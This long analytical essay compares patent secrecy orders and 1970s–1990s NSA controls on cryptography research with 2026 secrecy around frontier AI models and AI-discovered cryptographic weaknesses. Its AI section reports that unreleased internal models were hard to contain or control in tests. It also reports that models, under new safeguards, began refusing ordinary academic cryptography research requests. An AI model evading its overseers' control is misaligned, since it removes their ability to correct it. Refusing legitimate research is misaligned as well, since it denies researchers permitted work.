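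The agencies' remaining secrets could completely change any estimate of how long they stayed ahead. When Biham and Shamir asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that the IBM team had known, Coppersmith refused to answer.

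## What have secrecy orders and publication controls done to outside research?

The IBM team kept differential cryptanalysis secret by agreement with the NSA. Most outside researchers had made no such agreement, and officials generally could not classify their work. From 1940 the secrecy order was the government's main legal means of silencing them. In the late 1970s officials also turned to research grants and persuasion, and export law became a threat.

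### How a secrecy order works

A patent applicant must explain how the invention works, and the patent office publishes the explanation when it grants the patent. A secrecy order blocks both the grant and the publication, and makes it a crime for the inventor to disclose the invention. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations cited a Navy lawyer's 1950 testimony to show why a patent can reveal more than a product. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's hull paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story".

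Congress first authorised secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in July 1940. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how they worked in wartime. A patent examiner who thought an application bore on national defence sent it to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough for an order, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it early. The inventor got a standard letter that threatened prison and a fine, gave no route of appeal, and suggested offering the invention to the government.

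By June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, on roughly one application in 25. Among cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, about 45 per cent had received orders. Officials lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy, though two cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000.

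The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system in peacetime. Each order was to last a year unless an agency renewed it, and inventors gained a right to appeal and to claim compensation for the order itself. But Congress also let orders run without review during the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950 and for six months afterward. That period lasted until March 1979.

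The patent office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The office explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that inventors may petition to change or lift an order, but that it forwards their petitions to the defence agency for a decision. Some orders mainly prevent illegal exports and still allow fairly wide use of the technical data, including in patent applications in certain countries. Others apply the rules for classified documents, and a general order covers the remaining cases.

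Compensation has been rare. The House committee heard of only 29 compensation claims to the Defense Department since 1945, although the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. Eight of the claims were settled and ten were refused.

Secrecy orders could also outlast the classification of the inventions they covered. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft and saw commercial uses for them in test chambers and antennas. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

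### How many orders are in force

The latest figure is 6,543 secrecy orders in fiscal 2025, which a speaker gives in the video *Your patent sucks*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the last detailed count from the patent office, for fiscal 2024. The table adds earlier totals from the House committee and from articles the Federation published in 2013 and 2018.

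| Date | Orders in force |
|---|---|
| Mid-1951 | 3,435 |
| End of 1958 | 6,149 |
| Fiscal 1994 | 5,540 |
| Fiscal 2013 | 5,445 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 5,792 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 6,471 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 6,543 |

Most orders cover inventions that the government paid for or has some other interest in, so the rise does not mean that the government is silencing more outsiders. Orders on purely private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders, made up 76 of the 674 new orders in fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about one in nine, and there were none in 2024. The Navy and Air Force requested most of that year's 356 new orders. The NSA requested two, its only ones in the five years.

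John Doe orders are also the most vulnerable in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution sharply limits prior restraint, which is banning speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Yet the House committee found in 1980 that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and as of 2013 the Federation of American Scientists knew of no First Amendment challenge. Inventors who want patents have a reason to settle quietly, so the lack of cases does little to show whether the orders are lawful.

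### What the wartime orders did to invention

Gross, an economist at Duke University, used the mass release of November 1945 to measure the effects of secrecy. Officials tended to pick the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open ones would mislead. But because most orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for up to five years and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and looked at whether those kept secret longer did worse.

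Wartime secrecy orders seem to have reduced follow-on invention when the inventor had no contract with the main wartime research agency. For these inventors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive any later citations than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, relative to non-secret patents of the same age. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it later faded. This suggests that the country lost a few years of follow-on inventions to secrecy, but that people took up the original ideas once they were public.

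Gross also compared firms' patenting before and after the war. After adjusting for pre-war differences, firms whose wartime applications in a field had all been secret were 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field in 1946–50 than firms with hardly any secret applications. The gap was about 40 points for firms without research contracts and 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents. It was smaller but still measurable in the late 1950s.

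Gross studied commercial use by searching five Du Pont catalogues from 1938 to 1956 for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Typically about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had not reviewed appeared in a catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Secrecy orders therefore probably kept some products off the market for a few years, though other companies may have sold something similar.

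The orders also seem to have worked as intended. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. However, other wartime security rules covered many of the same projects, so the orders may not have been solely responsible.

The design has some important gaps. It compares long secrecy with short secrecy, not secrecy with openness. American patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross could not count citations from the war years. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing without disclosing the results, although Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and the opposite happened. The results also do not show how much the whole economy lost, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and there is no similar economy without orders to compare.

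### A test in peacetime

The 1951 Act lets researchers study ordinary years, but it is hard to measure what people would have built on a secret patent, because nobody can cite it while it is secret. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) instead studied the earlier public patents that secret ones had improved on. For example, if a public patent from 1983 led to an improvement in 1988 that the government kept secret until 1994, they counted how many other patents cited the 1983 patent from 1988 onwards. They then compared that count with the count for a similar patent whose improvement had not been secret.

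The study used secrecy orders of more than three years on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. It compared 505 earlier patents that the secret inventions had built on with 1,244 controls from the same fields and years. Each control had received as many citations as its counterpart up to the date of the order. During the secrecy period, the patents linked to secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations than the controls, or 41 per cent of the whole sample's average of 3.3. Extending the count to five years after publication widened the gap to 45 per cent, so the lost work was not merely delayed. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gave smaller reductions of 29 and 33 per cent.

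De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant effect for secrecy orders that lasted less than a year, which supports the idea that secrecy caused the decline. At that time the patent office did not publish applications until it granted the patents, usually after about two years, so an order that short should have made no difference.

They also considered whether people in military fields were still inventing but avoiding patents, or were under secrecy orders. Either could have produced the same result without reducing invention. But citations from organisations without military research contracts fell by about 72 per cent of their average, compared with 27 per cent for contractors. Citations also fell in fields that had no secrecy orders. These results make a real loss of follow-on invention more likely, though nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to patent.

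The decline was concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Inventors nearby may have learned about the work in other ways, or already known enough to do without it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not separate the effect of the missing patent document from that of the ban on talks, articles and demonstrations.

The 41 per cent applies to particular lines of invention, not to American invention as a whole. Inventors who didn't pursue one idea may have worked on another that was just as useful. The sample also leaves out orders that the government has never lifted, and the study does not measure commercial use. Neither study examines cryptography separately. Researchers in that field published mainly in papers and most didn't need patents, so the government could not control them through patent secrecy orders alone.

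### A letter and two orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium it was planning. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Meyer warned that presenting certain cryptography papers might expose the speakers and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The government treated cryptography with military uses as a munition, and publishing it to an international audience could count as exporting it. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

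The symposium went ahead, and the government did nothing. Some professors presented their students' papers for them, so that the universities would have to provide the legal defence. MIT held back copies of the paper on RSA for some months while its lawyers considered the risk. The Senate intelligence committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, which may well be true, but the people who received his warning had no way of knowing that.

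The next controversy began in October 1977, when a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the patent office sent Davida a secrecy order. He could describe the principles of his device only to federal agents, and faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone else. The letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no instructions for appealing.

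Three Seattle engineers, including Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they hoped to sell. Both cases drew protests and considerable press coverage. Officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. Davida's order lasted only about two months, but academics learned from it that a patent application could turn their own work into a state secret.

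### Inman's case for restraint

In January 1979 NSA director Bobby Inman took the unusual step of defending the agency in public. He told a military electronics association that unrestrained publication could seriously damage the NSA's two main jobs, reading foreign messages and protecting American ones.

Wallerstein explains the government's reasoning in more detail. Foreign governments could adopt a strong cipher from an American journal. A paper on codebreaking might do more damage by alerting a foreign government to a weakness in its own cipher. Publications could also expose weaknesses in American equipment, which the government replaced very slowly. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on others that it expected to last until 2030.

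The NSA also had a good reason not to give examples, since proving that a paper was harmful might have meant revealing which country's messages the agency could read. Differential cryptanalysis is the best evidence that the concern was real, because academics might have published it at any time and Inman could hardly have mentioned it in a speech. Bomgardner reports that the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler was worrying that same year about the "growing awareness and education of the world at large".

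Inman could also point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the act created a special category of restricted information about atomic weapons, and the government could apply those restrictions even to ideas that private citizens had developed. The government had no such general power over cryptography. In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence urged Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptology. Inman wanted academics to discuss the problem with the NSA and raised the possibility of legislation.

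### The researchers' reply

Many researchers objected that the NSA was asking them to give up publishing because of a danger it would not let them examine. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

Security was also an argument for publishing. Companies were starting to move money and records over computer networks, and needed good encryption to stop criminals and foreign agents from tampering with them. Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could therefore harm national security. American restrictions also would not stop foreigners from doing the same research.

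Inman's argument is more convincing for codebreaking methods than for new ciphers. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret long enough to be very valuable to the NSA, whereas outsiders soon caught up with GCHQ on public-key cryptography. Suppressing the American papers might have gained the agencies a few more years, but it would have delayed encryption for everyone else. Academic work on ciphers also depends on people attacking one another's designs, so it would have been difficult to encourage papers on new ciphers while suppressing papers on how to break them.

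### The voluntary review

The NSA already had some influence over research through grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of university science, agreed to let the NSA review cryptography proposals, but it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of projects by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that the two researchers talk to it about funding instead.

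The NSF funded both projects anyway. It approved Adleman's that December, on condition that he let the foundation review any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest's project, and the two sides did not agree on different wording and a grant until September 1981. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so the agency could see the papers early but could not delay their publication.

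The American Council on Education, an association of universities, had meanwhile set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. None had sought security clearance for the task, and they rejected compulsory prepublication review partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

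In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would promptly return them with any requests for changes or delay, explaining its reasons as far as possible. If the author disagreed, a committee of five could give its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three. The author could still ignore the advice. Everyone in the group agreed except Davida, who wrote a minority report against any restraints.

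By Wallerstein's count in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA raised concerns about two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not say whether the authors changed anything, so at most two papers changed because of these concerns. The field then published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers, so the ones the NSA saw may have been less sensitive.

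The NSA was not entirely happy either. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough might slip through, and it disliked journals reviewing papers at the same time as it did. This overlap became a problem in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The agency asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Without the leak, Biham and Shamir could not have warned Khafre's users about its weakness.

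### Open research and the export cases

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that scientists in other sensitive fields accept a similar review. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers, and one agency with enough expertise to judge them. A National Academy of Sciences panel that year favoured keeping most university research open.

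President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in directive NSDD-189. It says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that when the government needs to control federally funded research, it should do so by classifying it. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. The directive made informal pressure on universities harder to justify, but left existing laws in place, including those on exports and secret inventions.

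Export controls became the main source of conflict in the 1990s, when people could send software abroad in seconds. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after copies of his free encryption program, PGP, spread overseas, and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The State Department let another programmer, Phil Karn, export Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* as a book, but not a disk containing source code printed in it. The distinction did little for security, since a foreign programmer could type in or scan the printed code.

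The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. That spring another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid. Researchers therefore gained much of the freedom they wanted, but the courts did not settle how far the government could restrict publication.

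### What the controls achieved

We know of very few cryptography papers that the controls stopped. The Meyer letter frightened people but did not keep the disputed papers out of the symposium, and voluntary review affected at most two papers in its early period. The NSA did persuade Xerox to hold back Merkle's paper, until someone leaked it. The true number is probably higher, because the record would not show papers that their authors quietly abandoned. Cryptography nevertheless grew into a large open field during these years.

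The restrictions did more damage to products. The Seattle engineers could not sell their scrambler while the secrecy order was in force, but the export rules affected far more people. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 56-bit key of DES has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

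The export rules caused harm long after they ended. In the 1990s they made foreign messages easier to read. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak public keys designed for export, and that an attacker could trick them into using one, which put Americans at risk too.

Export rules also gave an advantage to programmers abroad. In the mid-1990s Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two programmers in Australia, wrote a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which much of the web came to rely on. Their work shows that the rules could not keep strong encryption within American borders. It is not evidence that researchers left the United States, because both men already lived in Australia.

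The effect on trust is harder to measure. The controls reinforced many academics' existing suspicions about DES, which made the NSA's genuine security advice less persuasive. But relations eventually improved. The agency began funding open cryptography research in 1982, and Diffie, once one of its best-known critics, later took part in its history conferences.

Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's history centre, concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the agency kept doing its job. This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, though the NSA may have lost access to some foreign messages without saying so. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that, with hindsight, he would have worried less about damage to the NSA's collection and more about how quickly the researchers could get encryption into use.

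## What is being kept secret in frontier AI, and by whom?

Since about 2000, cryptographers outside government have been able to publish most of what they find. In December 2026 the NSA was considering new limits on such research, because AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, already hide much of how they make their models, and the government does not publish all its rules for them.

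### Weights and training methods

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, but anyone who copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it for the price of the computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models on machines they control, and customers send requests to those machines.

Companies also keep weights secret for safety. A company can refuse dangerous requests, and cut off the people who make them, only while it controls the machines running the model. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. One of the new measures limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. A model with a trillion weights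 of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a thief who could get out only one megabyte a second would need about 23 days to copy it.

Some companies give their weights away. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it trained the model. A company that is trying to catch up has less to lose by publishing, and it gains users and a reputation.

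Training methods include the choice of data, the order of the training stages and many settings. Companies hide these mainly from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, data or training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That delay looks commercial, because few such papers would help somebody build a weapon, but rivals could use almost any improvement in training.

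### Unreleased models

A company can disclose a model without releasing it to the public. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This gave defenders some time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Neither company hid its model's existence, so other researchers knew what was possible.

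Outsiders know much less about models that companies have not announced. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in tests. According to the report, many employees no longer thought the strongest models were safe to release, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

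Most of this comes from unnamed employees. The companies have since confirmed a small part of it by announcing, in December, cryptographic weaknesses found in tests of unreleased models. They have not said how capable those models are in general. Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company is holding a model back. If its staff can use the model to build the next one, withholding it for safety may also give the company a commercial advantage.

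### Unpublished government rules

The US government has not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders cannot check what a company must do before releasing one. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a partial account without naming sources. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and cannot fully explain why officials keep it quiet, but calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

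Some of this secrecy may be sensible. A company could train a model to pass published tests, and publishing officials' reasons for rejecting a model might reveal a danger that nobody had dealt with yet. But that hardly justifies hiding the rules themselves. Officials issued patent secrecy orders under a published law, so inventors could read what powers the government had over them. When the rules are unpublished, a company cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model is late because officials think it is dangerous or because it is unfinished.

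### Cryptographic attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic was much more open about an attack it published on 28 July 2026 against HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. HAWK belongs to post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because it could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms quickly. Nobody is known to have built one, but NIST has been choosing replacements so that people can switch in time.

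HAWK had survived two years of expert review when one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so a key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would now take about 2⁶⁴, which a rich attacker could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

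Publication did little harm, because nobody had put HAWK into use. It also spared NIST from adopting a weak standard.

Anthropic published a second set of results, on lattice cryptography, in the days before the December announcements. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and several of NIST's post-quantum standards use it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government before publishing them. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Structured lattices have a repeating pattern that keeps keys short but that an attacker might exploit. The papers are public, so other cryptographers can judge the results for themselves.

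### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

The companies did not publish the weaknesses they found in cryptography already in use. VandeHei says they had been discussing the subject privately with the Trump administration since the summer. The government announced the findings on 2 December, when the NSA told operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems (notice quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

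According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA also issued technical guidance telling operators to find and remove several methods not approved for national security systems, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that cannot switch yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The NSA would hardly have recommended this if it thought the new discoveries made RSA useless at every key size, but the guidance reveals little else about what is affected.

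On the same day, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Cloudflare handles a large share of the world's web traffic. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Prince could not give the details, but advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. So the secret had already spread from the companies that found the weaknesses to at least one that had to defend against them.

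In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

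They named no algorithms. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Attackers might learn something from the dates, such as which models were strong enough to make the discovery. But historians will eventually need those dates to measure the time between the secret discovery and its open rediscovery.

The dates would also help show how independent the two discoveries were. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had identified a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography and OpenAI had reproduced it, which may refer to one of the same findings. If OpenAI knew what to look for, its success is weaker evidence of how easily a third company could find the weakness unaided. The companies' use of the word "separately" suggests that OpenAI did not know, but they gave no details.

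### How urgent is the threat?

Officials and companies described the danger in noticeably different words:

| Date | Who was speaking | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA, to operators of national security systems | Together with quantum computing, the discoveries present "a significant threat" |
| 2 December | NSA and two other US agencies, to the public | The recent advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" |
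| 3 December | British cybersecurity officials | There is "no immediate threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" |

The NSA put its name to both of the first two on the same day. They are compatible because one was for people who protect military and intelligence secrets and the other was for everybody else. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A message that has to stay secret for 20 years is already unsafe to send with the old method if an attack becomes practical in five. A card payment needs protection for a much shorter time.

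The phrase "immediate and widespread" also does not cover an attack that is possible now but so expensive that only a government could use it, and only on a few targets. VandeHei's account suggests the companies were less advanced than that. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this.

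The companies' plans for their own systems may be better evidence than the words they use. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish the switch under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish in several years' time but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Changing cryptography throughout a large company is expensive and disruptive, so they would be unlikely to hurry just for appearances. The official notice was unusual too. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

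### The reported pause

Several news organisations have reported that the NSA asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses in encryption. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists most of the reports in order. The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. According to a later story in the *New York Times*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had received a request from the agency to pause such work. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.

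Reuters gave the most detail that day, in a report published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's had more or less stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

Research could continue with hardly anybody seeing it, rather than halt completely. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that the NSA wanted the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

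The reports agree on the main point, though they may share some sources. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true of AI in general even if the agency asked for a pause in codebreaking research. The NSA probably made some request of this kind, but its terms are unclear, as is how free the companies felt to refuse.

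### What the NSA is considering

The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA is also considering lasting restrictions and has shown the companies a draft. None of the restrictions is known to be in force as a government rule. Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Employees of private companies often need clearances for secret government projects, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. A clearance rule would go well beyond the voluntary review that the NSA accepted after the disputes of 1977 to 1981. Companies that employ experts from all over the world would have to ask for exemptions or keep foreign staff off the work. One source said that some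 non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own research if officials classified it.

Another proposal would limit paying customers' use of AI models to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Companies have already started imposing such limits themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. By 8 December, Grubbs was hearing from colleagues that the models had begun to refuse requests for help with ordinary academic research, in some cases requests they would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic announced broad new restrictions on using its models for cryptography while Grubbs was writing.

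A safeguard that stops a model from helping with attacks on ciphers is difficult to write well, because it will also stop the model from helping designers test their own ciphers. A company could exempt researchers it has vetted, but it would then decide who can do cryptography with the best tools.

The NSA is also considering a requirement that it see any significant finding first. This resembles prepublication review, but would also cover results that nobody meant to publish. Seeing findings first would help officials warn defenders early, as they did on 2 December. But the NSA also reads foreign messages, and could be tempted to use a weakness for a while before letting anyone fix it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls how the agency's influence on the Dual_EC_DRBG standard damaged trust in its advice. There is no evidence that the NSA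 plans to exploit the new findings, but the proposals as reported include nothing to reassure people who suspect it might.

### Reasons for and against the restrictions

The government has not publicly defended a pause or the proposed rules, so its reasons are known mostly from unnamed officials and from people who agree with them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and an unfinished attack might be very useful to a government with plenty of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on 6 December and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

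Fear of theft is a good reason to secure the findings, which the companies say they have done, but a weaker reason to stop looking for more. A pause leaves less research to steal, but a spy who copied the weights of a strong enough model could use it to work on the same problems. The company would then have gained little from pausing, and would know less about which systems to repair first. Protecting the weights seems at least as important as controlling the research.

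The companies' objections are mild, since they are cooperating with the government. In the joint statement they said they test their models partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States do research too, and cited an article the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published in *Fortune* that week. According to their paraphrase, she argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

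Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects foreign AI companies to freely do whatever research Americans are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Another Reuters source said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while by some estimates China's models were only about 90 days behind American ones.

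Soghoian is probably right that nobody can keep a mathematical fact secret forever, but the government may not need to. If secrecy gives banks and hospitals another year to change their systems, it is useful even if a foreign laboratory later finds the same weakness. How useful depends on how fast rivals find it and how fast people switch systems. This is a better reason to withhold a known attack than to stop looking for attacks, because defenders cannot prepare for a weakness they don't know about.

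Castro and Grubbs worry more about what restrictions would do to American research. Castro, who writes for a technology think tank, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and government more exposed. He thinks the proposals could be the most significant US controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the restrictions could be catastrophic for public research. University researchers need the companies' models to keep up, and a company can withdraw them without a law, a court case or a public explanation. In the 1970s the NSA had to write to inventors and funding bodies one at a time, but it could now reach most of the field at once if a few companies changed their models at its request.

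## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

The NSA's reported proposals rest on the idea that a government can gain something by keeping mathematics secret. Judging by the cases from Colossus to the export rules, outsiders usually rediscover secret ideas, and rivals may learn them long before the public does. Even a short lead can be worth having if defenders use it. But secret work misses outside criticism, and destroyed machines and records are hard to replace. AI differs enough from wartime codebreaking that each lesson needs testing again.

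### How quickly others catch up

GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, but outsiders had it within about six years. The closest AI equivalent to that lag is the time between the release of a closed model, which customers can use only through its maker, and the release of an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

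Researchers who test hacking ability mostly find longer gaps. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on a separate index of hacking ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short tasks and simulated company networks. Breaking all the way into one of those networks takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026. The table also includes an average for general ability from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

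| Date (2026) | Ability | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | General, average | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| July | Hacking | AISI | 4–7 months |
| October | Hacking | Barry | 6–7 months |
| December | General, best open-weight model | Raschka | 93 days |
| December | General, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 177 days |
| December | Hacking, simulated networks | AISI | About 5 months |

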